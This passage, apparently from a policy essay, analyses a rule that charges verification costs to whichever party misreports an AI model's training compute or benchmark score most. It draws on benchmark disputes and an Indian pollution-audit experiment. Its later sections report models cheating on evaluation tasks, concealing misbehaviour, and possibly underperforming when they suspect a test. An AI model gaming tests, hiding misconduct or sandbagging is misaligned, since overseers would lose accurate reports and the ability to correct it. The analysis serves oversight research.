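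If the developer reports the truth, the halfway point between the two reports is 1.25 × 10^25. The verifier finds a higher figure about 39% of the time, and the developer then pays. If the developer reports 0.95 × 10^25 instead, the halfway point drops to 1.125 × 10^25 and the developer pays about 66% of the time. Misreporting therefore adds about $0.27 million to the developer's expected bill when there is a check.

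When there is no check, the developer avoids the duties by misreporting. The probability of a check is one half, so by the break-even condition for random checks, misreporting pays if avoiding the duties is worth more than about $0.27 million. The next table shows the same calculation for other reports.

| Developer reports | Chance of paying if checked | Added to expected bill if checked | Duties apply if unchecked |
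|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^25 (true) | 39% | – | Yes |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 50% | $0.11 million | Yes |
| 0.99 × 10^25 | 62% | $0.23 million | No |
| 0.95 × 10^25 | 66% | $0.27 million | No |
| 0.5 × 10^25 | 95% | $0.56 million | No |

Like the seller's $50,000 bonus in the shipment example, the developer's stake changes all at once at the threshold. Lowering the reported figure from 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^25 gains the developer nothing, but lowering it to just below 10^25 removes all the duties, so a self-interested developer would report either the truth or a figure slightly under the threshold.

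A regulator could reduce this jump by phasing in the duties. Suppose the full duties cost $5 million. If the cost rose evenly from zero at 10^25 operations to the full amount at 2 × 10^25, a developer with a true figure of 1.2 × 10^25 could save only $1 million by misreporting, instead of $5 million.

A more precise verifier would also help, but only up to a point. With a σ of 40%, about what document review might achieve, misreporting would pay if the duties cost more than about $0.10 million. That threshold would rise to $0.69 million with a σ of 5%, and to $1 million, the whole bill, with an exact verifier. Using the middle of the three figures instead of the verifier's figure would be slightly worse. The developer would then escape the duties in the roughly 13% of checks where the verifier found less than 10^25, and misreporting would pay if the duties cost more than about $0.24 million.

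No published estimate seems to isolate what the EU's systemic-risk duties cost for a single model, so it is hard to compare $0.27 million exactly with the cost of complying. The amount is less than the roughly $400,000 in model credits that METR used to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. It is also small next to the cost of training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates of $60 million to $120 million for a training run like Llama 3.1 405B's. At the same cost per operation, the run in the example would cost roughly $19 million to $38 million, so misreporting would save money if the duties cost more than about 1% of the training cost.

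The duties probably cost more for a developer that starts from nothing, while one that already tests its models and protects them from theft would save less by avoiding them. A developer above the threshold can also try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk, and if doing so costs little and is likely to work, lying is worth less. But if avoiding the duties were worth $2 million, the regulator would have to check 88% of such reports to make this misreport unprofitable.

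In most cases there would be no challenger. The regulator could then use a tolerance band, charging the developer if the verifier's figure differed from its report by more than 30% of the report. An honest developer would pay about 5% of the time, and one that falsely reported 0.95 × 10^25 would pay about 42% of the time. Misreporting would be profitable if the duties cost more than about $0.38 million. The band deters misreporting more strongly here than the furthest-pays rule does, mainly because an honest developer would rarely pay.

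The AI Act's fines are much larger than any of these bills, at up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission can impose them only for intentional or negligent breaches, and a developer that reported 0.95 × 10^25 could argue that its estimate was honest and within the permitted 30%. A verification bill would be easier to impose in such a case because nobody has to prove what the developer was thinking. Cankaya raises a similar problem for treaties, where a mismatch might come from cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the verifier's software.

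### Computing that nobody declares

The furthest-pays rule compares reports, so it doesn't cover a training run that nobody reports. Suppose a developer declares one run of 0.9 × 10^25 operations but doesn't report another of 3 × 10^25. The verifier checks the declared run and finds 0.9 × 10^25, exactly as reported, so the developer pays nothing.

For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats declared and undeclared computing as separate problems. It divides the problem of undeclared computing into two tasks, accounting for all the computing in known data centres and making sure that nobody has a hidden one.

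For known data centres, the verifier can add up the time the chips were available and subtract the time it can explain. Suppose a developer has 20,000 H100 chips for 90 days, or 1.8 million chip-days. It declares 375,000 chip-days for the training run in the earlier example and 1.25 million for serving customers, and the verifier confirms both. That leaves 175,000 chip-days unexplained. A run at the threshold of 10^25 operations would need about 293,000 chip-days at 40% utilisation and 195,000 at 60%, so the unexplained time is too short to hide one. But if the verifier could confirm only 90% of the customer work, the unexplained time would rise to 300,000 chip-days, which is enough to hide a run at either rate. If a developer had several data centres, the verifier would need to combine their accounts, because the developer could spread a run across them.

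The verifier therefore has to check the customer work as well as the training. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a developer with its own data centre could claim to use 80% of it for customers while using all of it for training. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) examines how a verifier could test such a claim by re-running a random sample of the recorded customer requests. If one record in 1,000 is false, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record. For a service that handles two trillion tokens a day, re-running the sample would take roughly 0.001% of the service's compute, although imitating the original chips' arithmetic would probably multiply that by ten or more.

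To find hidden data centres, Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and that regulators keep a map of large computing clusters. A US executive order from 2023 required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would reach the EU threshold in about three days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes tracking chips from the factory instead, because few companies make them and a hidden data centre may be hard to spot. Employees can also report a hidden training run, and EU law already protects those who do.

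Even a complete account of compute might not be enough for a treaty between rivals. Cankaya expects that a model's total training compute, or the split between training and customer use, would reveal too little to prevent covert development, and wants verifiers to be able to identify each workload.

The furthest-pays rule could also make hiding a training run slightly more attractive, because a developer that declares a run may have to pay for verification even if it reports honestly. In the example, an honest developer pays 39% of the time when the regulator checks. A regulator that adopted the rule would therefore need a separate and much larger penalty for undeclared runs, and some way of finding them.

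## Applying the rule to reported capability

EU law at least defines training compute. Capability is harder to pin down, because a model's score depends heavily on how someone tests it.

### Opposite motives, same distance

Developers want to impress customers and investors, but they also have a reason to understate dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers, if a high score leads to restrictions. Proposals from 2026 would give them more reason to understate these skills. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a draft US bill under which licensed verifiers would report non-compliant or threatening models to attorneys general, who could ask a court for an injunction. Anthropic has gone further, proposing that the government be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky.

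A single score can give a developer reasons both to overstate and to understate what its model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the company's new flagship model in September 2026, advertises a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. That score may attract companies that want to find flaws in their own software, but it may also worry a regulator. If customers and the regulator see the same score, a developer that advertises a strong model to customers will find it harder to tell the regulator that the model is weak.

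The furthest-pays rule uses only the size of an error, not its direction. If one party reports 40%, another reports 60% and the verifier finds 50%, each is 10 points off and they split the bill. If the test measures a dangerous skill, a regulator may consider the low report worse, because it could lead to a release without proper safeguards, while the high one would lead to unnecessary precautions. The regulator could therefore count errors below the verifier's figure double. The party that reported 40% would then pay whenever the verifier found more than about 47%, instead of more than 50%.

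### Epoch's check of GPQA scores

Some of the best public evidence on developers' accuracy comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of leading models. Epoch compared the scores developers reported with its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions written by experts. For each of eight developers, it chose the best-performing model it had tested, all released between 2023 and 2025.

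| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
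| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

(Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from another evaluator that the company had endorsed.)

For each model, Epoch tested whether chance could explain the difference, assuming its own score was correct apart from the standard error. None of the differences was significant at the 5% level, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

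The conclusion is convincing for large overstatements, but the test would miss small ones. The standard error is 2.5 points, so a developer could overstate its score by almost 5 points without the difference being statistically significant. Six of the seven scores that developers reported are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch's, at least six of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of mild overstatement.

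The test may also be too easy to pass. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this benchmark, so a standard error of 2 to 3 points probably comes mainly from the limited number of questions. Since the developers used the same questions, that part of the error shouldn't explain a difference between their scores and Epoch's. Epoch warns that the comparison covers one model per developer and that other benchmarks might give different results.

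Nobody charged these developers for Epoch's work, so a verification bill can't explain their accuracy. They probably knew that others would run the same test and notice a large exaggeration. The furthest-pays rule may have little left to improve when a benchmark is well known and outsiders can run it cheaply.

### Disputed scores

Some scores differ by much more than this, though most of the documented gaps have explanations other than misreporting. In December 2024, OpenAI said that its o3 model could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Epoch measured about 10% after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. BusinessGhana reported that OpenAI's higher figure probably came from a version that used more computing power than the public one, and that OpenAI had also published a lower-bound score in December. OpenAI may well have believed both of its figures,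 but a customer who remembered only the higher one would have expected a better model than the one on sale.

An earlier gap has never been fully explained. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch measured 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in test settings but couldn't identify which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and other settings.

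Meta's Llama 4 is closer to a real misreport. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was unhappy at Meta, but he was describing his own company's work. Llama 4 Maverick still passed Epoch's GPQA comparison, with the largest difference of the eight. A check on one benchmark can easily miss exaggeration on others.

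A developer can also mislead people with accurate scores by choosing which tests to report. In DeepSeek's own results, its V4 Pro model was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score, so at least that figure was accurate. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro got 90% on GPQA and Opus 4.6 got 91%. On PortBench, a private programming test that DeepSeek couldn't have reported, they got 44% and 60%.

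The furthest-pays rule wouldn't charge DeepSeek for this, because every figure it reported could match the verifier's exactly. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of how misleading a choice of questions can be. Two models each solve half of all possible questions, but the test contains only questions that the first model solves and the second doesn't. The first model gets 100% and the second 0%, and both scores are correct.

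The remedy is to choose the tests before anyone sees the results, as CAISI did with its benchmarks. CAISI is part of the US government, which is not neutral between American and Chinese companies, so committing to the tests in advance also helps restrain the verifier.

Another weakness of public tests is that their questions can end up in a model's training data. The Chinese company Z.ai claimed that its GLM-5.2 model fell roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI considers free of this problem. PortBench and the standard benchmarks may measure different skills. But if leaked questions did inflate a public score, a verifier using the same questions would get the same inflated score and charge nobody.

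### One model, two official scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that measures how efficiently a model plays unfamiliar games without instructions, compared with people. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs the official tests. A model needs software called a harness to pass it each screen, send its moves to the game and control what it can remember.

In July 2026, OpenAI objected to the official ARC-AGI-3 harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under these conditions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of cutting them off, the same model scored 38.3%.

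ARC Prize now reports results under two set-ups. Its Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the developer designed for the model. In September, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

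Suppose OpenAI reports 99.9% and a sceptical rival reports 65%. OpenAI pays if the verifier uses the Standard harness and finds 62.7%, but the rival pays if the verifier uses the Provider Adapter and finds 99.9%. The model is the same in both cases, and nobody has made a measurement error.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter is closer to what OpenAI's customers use. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison between Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

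### What the parties must fix in advance

Before anyone reports a score, the parties need to agree on what it should measure. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between finding the most a model can do and comparing models under equal conditions. To find a model's maximum capability, the parties should use the best harness a capable user could reasonably build. To compare models, they should keep the harness, scoring and budget the same for every model.

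The harness can change scores even on ordinary programming tests. The Decoder reports that Epoch found the same model's scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, differed by up to 15 points between harnesses. The company that hosts a model can affect scores more. GLM-4.6, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, scored around 80% on GPQA through some hosting companies and below 40% through others. Some of these companies cut answers short or allowed less text than they advertised.

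CAISI avoids the hosting problem by running open-weight models on its own servers. It also reproduces some of the developer's scores before relying on its own, which would be a sensible first step under the furthest-pays rule. If the verifier can't reproduce a score that nobody disputes, the parties should fix the set-up before they charge anyone.

The agreement also needs to specify the wording of the prompt and the tools the model may use. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* blocks internet access and removes the later history of each software project, because that history contains the human solution.

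The number of attempts allowed can greatly change a score. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. A developer that counts any success in five would report 83%, while a verifier that allows one attempt would find 30%.

Averaging more attempts also reduces chance variation. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* uses a single run. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with its reasoning effort set to none but 17.5% with it set to low. One run at each setting isn't enough to tell whether this difference is a real quirk of the model or partly luck.

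The token budget is another common source of disagreement, because models often do better when they can work for longer. OpenAI cites a test of hacking skills by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget.

An agreed budget helps only if the verifier keeps to it. ARC Prize limits each run to $10,000, but the costs it published for Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results range from about $17,000 to almost $50,000. ARC Prize may define a run more narrowly than this comparison assumes. But if the result determined who paid a large bill, the discrepancy would give the losing party an obvious reason to contest the charge.

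The parties also need a tolerance band that suits the test. ARC Prize uses a similar band when it checks outside entries. It accepts a score if the entry's results on public and unpublished tasks differ by no more than 3 points for ARC-AGI-2 or 15 points for ARC-AGI-3. The limit is higher for ARC-AGI-3 because its two sets of tasks differ more in difficulty.

Finally, the parties must decide what counts as a success. Models sometimes cheat, for example by finding a hidden answer instead of solving the problem. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4 at about 13 hours on its measure of task length, but lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after removing successes that came from cheating.

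### How the scale decides who pays

METR (2026) had a larger version of this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks and estimates how long a task it can complete half the time, measuring length by how long the task would take a person. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, 71 hours when it left out the attempts that involved cheating, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates reliable.

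Suppose these figures had come from three parties. One developer reports 11.3 hours, another reports 270, and the verifier finds 71. Which developer pays depends on how the parties measure distance from the verifier's figure.

| Scale | Error of the 11.3-hour report | Error of the 270-hour report | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 59.7 hours | 199 hours | The developer that reported 270 |
| Doublings (logarithmic) | 2.7 doublings | 1.9 doublings | The developer that reported 11.3 |

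The logarithmic scale measures the gap between two figures by how many times the smaller must be doubled to reach the larger. The halfway point between the reports is about 141 hours on the ordinary scale and 55 hours on the logarithmic one. If the verifier's figure falls between these two points, who pays depends only on which scale is used.

(The example treats METR's highest figure as exactly 270 hours. If it were more than about 446 hours, the higher report would be further away on both scales.)

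The halfway point between two different reports is always lower on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one, so the logarithmic scale favours whoever reports more. A developer will therefore argue for the scale that favours the report it expects to make, so the parties should choose the scale before they know their results.

For task length, the logarithmic scale makes more sense. An error of 10 hours matters much more for a model that can manage only one hour of work than for one that can manage 300. The uncertainty in METR's estimates is also closer to proportional than to fixed. Its 95% confidence interval for the 11.3-hour estimate runs from 5 to 40 hours. Finally, the logarithmic scale penalizes understatement more, which suits a test of dangerous skills.

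A better scale doesn't make the measurement more precise. The confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, so a different set of tasks could easily have put the verifier's estimate below 55 hours and made the other developer pay.

Percentage scores have the same problem. If the eight developers in Epoch's comparison had agreed that whoever was furthest from Epoch's score would pay for all the tests, four reasonable ways to measure the error would have given four different answers about who should pay.

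| Scale | Furthest from Epoch's score | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | Meta | 2.8 points |
| Percentage of Epoch's score | Mistral | 5.3% |
| Epoch's standard errors | Meta and Mistral, tied | 1.0 |
| Odds of a correct answer | Google | Odds 14% too high |

(The odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Google is ahead of Meta on this scale by less than the rounding in the scores.)

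None of these developers clearly did anything wrong, yet one or two of them would pay for everyone. This is a good reason to use a tolerance band. With a band of 5 points, none of the eight would pay.

Odds are a sensible scale for scores near 100%, because going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures. CAISI uses a version of this scale to combine results from many tests. But a score of 100% has infinite odds, so a developer's report of 100% would be infinitely far from a verifier's finding of 99.9%. A scheme that used odds would have to cap the highest and lowest scores.

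### Why understatement is harder to catch

A test score is usually a minimum measure of what a model can do. A model that solves a problem without cheating or having seen the answer is capable of solving it, but a model that fails may have been able to succeed with better tools, more time or a different prompt. OpenAI's playbook recommends calling the score a lower bound when evaluators have done all they can and performance is still rising.

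A developer can understate a skill more easily than overstate it. Overstating a score generally requires inventing a result, tolerating cheating or training on the questions, whereas a developer can understate one by running a half-hearted test and accurately reporting the result, even if it suspects that the model can do much more. Comparing figures under the rule won't reveal this unless the verifier tries harder than the developer did.

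Safeguards can also lower a score. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and someone might later find a way around the refusal. CAISI therefore measured the capabilities of some American models with some of their safeguards turned off. A verifier with access only to the public version may have to count a refusal as a failure.

A developer can avoid the comparison by reporting nothing. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on tests of hacking skills. CAISI then found that the model was probably better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model, and about as good as Opus 4.6. Z.ai may not have meant to hide this, but the furthest-pays rule can't charge a developer for a missing score, just as it can't for an undeclared training run.

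There seems to be no proven public case of a developer deliberately understating a dangerous capability. That is only mildly reassuring, because a successful understatement would look like an honest low score.

Models might also hold back in tests without their developers wanting them to. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead its developers to remove knowledge from it or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still scored between 99.6% and 100%. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected a test, compared with none in versions without that situation. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.5 didn't hold back in this test, but weaker evidence about how it would behave if it didn't suspect one.

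METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated and sometimes concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that people had noticed, because this suggested they would also notice worse problems. It would be more worried if a future model showed much less bad behaviour, because the model might have learned to hide it. Similarly, if a model shows no visible underperformance, it may not be underperforming or it may be hiding it.

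### When the report and the verifier's figure are both too low

Suppose a regulator requires safeguards for any model that can solve more than 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. One model can solve 60% with the best available harness. Its developer tests it with a simple harness and reports 30%. An outside research group builds a better harness, gets 58% and reports that. The verifier also uses a simple harness and finds 32%.

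The developer's report is 2 points from the verifier's figure and the research group's is 26 points away, so the research group pays the whole bill even though its report was nearly right. The settled figure is 32% if the verifier's figure is final or if the parties use the median of the three figures, 31% if they average the verifier's figure with the nearer report, and 30% in final-offer arbitration. The developer avoids the safeguards in every case.

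The furthest-pays rule is worse here than an equal split, where the research group would pay half the bill, or public payment, where it would pay nothing. The rule rewards reports that match what the verifier is likely to find, so a group that knows which harness the verifier uses will probably keep quiet or report something near 32%, and the regulator would lose the only report that could have warned it.

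A more precise verifier makes this worse. The research group pays whenever the verifier's result falls below 44%, the halfway point between the two reports. If the verifier's results average 32% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the group pays about 79% of the time. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it pays more than 99% of the time. Greater precision helps when the verifier is right on average, but here it mostly makes the wrong party more likely to pay. Metals traders face the same risk when poor sampling gives all three laboratories the same wrong number.

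One fix is to treat the verifier's first result as a minimum. A party that reports a higher figure could give the verifier its harness, and the verifier would repeat the test with it. If the new result were 57%, the developer's figure would be off by 27 points and the research group's by 1. The developer would pay, and the safeguards would apply. Understating a skill would then be risky whenever outsiders might find a better way to test it.

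The verifier would have to check that the higher score didn't come from cheating or leaked answers. It should also repeat the highest-scoring test before using its result, because the highest of several scores tends to be partly luck. If five equally good runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest will be about 3.5 points above the average.

This repair depends on outsiders having enough access to test the model properly, which is easier with open-weight models. It could also be unfair to a developer if the better harness didn't exist when the developer reported its score. The regulator could use the new score to set safeguards, but charge the developer only if that harness, or a similar one, was available at the time.

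Outside testers can't correct a low score if the model holds back whenever it recognises a test. The developer may honestly believe the score, and everyone who tests the model may get the same result. Charging the party whose estimate is furthest from that result for verification would put pressure on the few people who had noticed something odd. Access to the model's reasoning and to records of its behaviour in ordinary use would be more useful than another test score.

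The regulator can at least ask for scores at several token budgets. If the verifier finds 20% with 10 million tokens and 32% with 100 million, the score may well keep rising with a larger budget. The developer's 30% and the verifier's 32% would then be poor evidence that the model is below the 50% limit, even though they agree closely.

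## Who chooses and pays the verifier

A verifier can get a wrong figure by accident, because its harness is poor, or on purpose, to please one of the parties. Doing it on purpose is easy under the furthest-pays rule.

In the shipment example, the buyer reports 100 and the seller reports 110, so the seller pays the $2,000 bill if the expert reports less than 105, and the buyer pays it if the expert reports more. Suppose the expert measures 104.8. The seller should pay, but if the seller is a regular client, the expert could report 105.2 so that the buyer pays instead. The expert's σ is 3, so nobody could tell a change of 0.4 units from ordinary error.

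Even a small bias matters if the expert applies it in every case. If the two reports are equally far from the truth and the expert adds 1.5 units to everything it measures, the seller pays about 31% of the bills instead of half. A buyer that notices will start reporting higher figures too, because the party that best predicts the expert's figure avoids the bill. The rule can therefore encourage accurate reports only if the expert would find the same figure whichever party it expected to pay.

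### Four separate decisions

The furthest-pays rule determines who ultimately pays the verifier. Someone must also select the verifier, set the fee and advance the money, and different parties can do each of these. In US disputes over medical bills, both sides advance the arbitrator's fee, the loser ultimately pays it, and the government caps it.

A central fund could pay the verifier the same fee whatever it finds, then collect the money from the party whose report was least accurate. The verifier would have no financial stake in who lost, and the parties would still have a financial reason to report accurately.

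There is some theoretical support for leaving the final cost with the parties. Bijkerk, Karamychev and Swank (2013), in *Aggressive Reporting and Probabilistic Auditing in a Principles-Based Environment*, model a firm that wants the public to overestimate its value and an auditor that can investigate and learn the truth. There are no fines, but each of them bears part of the cost of an investigation. If the firm's share is too small, its reports contain little information. If the share is large enough, the reports become useful, and the auditor generally investigates high ones more often. (Unlike under the furthest-pays rule, the firm pays its share even if its report was right.)

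The central fund should cover the full cost of verification, because a verifier that pays for its own work will accept vague reports. In the model, values run from 0 to 1, and a firm in effect reports a range. Guessing the middle of that range gives an average error of a quarter of its width. If an investigation costs the auditor as much as an error of 0.05 would, the auditor has no reason to investigate a range narrower than 0.2.

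### The Gujarat experiment

The best field evidence on this comes from factories in India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to file a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The state could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so at least some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

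Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

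1. A random draw matched each plant with an auditor, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat checks got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter got $800 and the least accurate quarter got $700.

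Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of readings that auditors reported as legal, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
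| Average understatement, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the dust limit, while the repeat checks found that 59% broke it. The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, though auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

Better auditors joining the new system can't explain this. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more pollution at the plants they had been randomly assigned to. The average difference within firms was 0.13 standard deviations, which for one common measure of water pollution equals 89% of the legal limit.

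Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped.

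The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator usually threatened to close plants or cut off their power only when they exceeded a limit many times over, so accurate audits gave plants slightly above the limit little reason to pollute less.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show how much each of the four parts contributed, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them as a package and had too few plants to test them separately. The comparison in the table also comes from the end of the second year, when all four were in force.

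Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began, and didn't jump under the old one. However, auditors were also allocated afresh that year, with 27 firms taking part instead of 18, and this could have contributed to the jump.

The accuracy payments are the part of the experiment most like the furthest-pays rule, since auditors were ranked by their distance from a second measurement and the least accurate were paid less. However, the auditors were the ones who lost money, and the plants paid nothing for a wrong figure. The formula also averaged the differences across pollutants, so an auditor could offset an understatement of one by overstating another.

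Duflo and colleagues think that most of the parts would be weak alone. An auditor could keep a higher fee without doing more work. Repeat checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Assigning auditors at random would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. These arguments are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

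The new system cost about $1,300 per plant and may have produced benefits of about $7,300, though the researchers call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect could fade if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### The verifier's own incentives

A verifier can save money by inventing figures instead of measuring. Suppose measuring costs the shipment expert $1,500 of the $2,000 fee, and a second laboratory secretly repeats one measurement in five and always recognises an invented figure. Inventing figures is then less profitable than measuring only if the expert loses more than $7,500 when caught.

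An invented figure can be hard to recognise. If most shipments hold about 105 units, an expert that always reports 105 without measuring will usually be close. The organiser can detect this by including some shipments whose unusual contents it already knows. An expert that reports 105 for a shipment of 80 clearly hasn't measured it. Similarly, an AI regulator could include a training record with a known false operation count among the records it asks a verifier to examine.

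Honest reporters make this problem worse, because a verifier that expects honesty has little reason to check. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) call this the verifier's dilemma in *It Takes Two*, their study of blockchains. They prove that no system of rewards and penalties can keep both sides honest all the time if verifiers only answer yes or no, honest work always passes, and checking costs something. The result doesn't apply when errors are planted, because a verifier that doesn't check will miss them.

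A verifier that has to give a number can't approve everything, but it could copy one of the reports or side with the party that usually wins. In the Asahi example, an umpire that never tested anything and always agreed with the refiner would have billed the right party in 86% of the cases involving clean doré. Sealing the reports until the verifier has recorded its figure prevents copying, and removing the parties' names from the samples makes it harder to favour the usual winner. Hiding the parties' identities is difficult in AI, where a verifier can often recognise the model it is testing.

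Verifiers can also overcharge, because neither party has much reason to bargain over the bill. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects to pay only $300 of an extra $1,000. A fixed fee prevents this but gives the verifier more reason to do less work, since it keeps whatever it doesn't spend. This is why the Gujarat fee had to cover the full cost of an audit and the system also needed repeat checks. A fixed fee also stops a verifier from charging whatever a party would pay to avoid a bad result, though it doesn't stop the verifier from asking for a bribe.

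If the loser pays only after the result, a verifier has a reason to find against whoever is more likely to pay. Suppose a university and a large laboratory dispute a figure and the verifier's bill is $1 million. If the university has a 60% chance of paying if it loses and the laboratory is certain to pay, the verifier expects to collect $400,000 more by finding against the laboratory. If both parties deposit the full amount in advance, the verifier gets the same money either way and the winner gets its deposit back. New York's attorney general used a related remedy in a 2008 agreement with credit rating agencies, which required upfront payment for ratings.

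The hope of repeat business is harder to remove. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Rotation helps only if the client doesn't choose the next verifier. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent false reports, because an auditor with a lenient reputation could find another plant. Metals traders also rotate umpire laboratories, from a list both parties have accepted. A party might therefore strike off a laboratory that keeps finding against it. A random draw from a list that neither party can edit would be safer. In complex work, where a verifier needs time to learn how a company operates, the draw could assign the same verifier for several years.

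Repeat checks are much better at catching invented figures than at catching a small bias. Suppose the expert adds 1.5 units to every measurement and a second laboratory is equally precise. The average difference between their results would be twice its standard error only after about 32 repeat checks. If the second laboratory repeats one measurement in five, that takes about 160 shipments. A refinery might handle that many, but an AI regulator may order only a few checks a year, so it can't rely on repeat checks alone to keep a verifier neutral.

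### AI auditors in 2026

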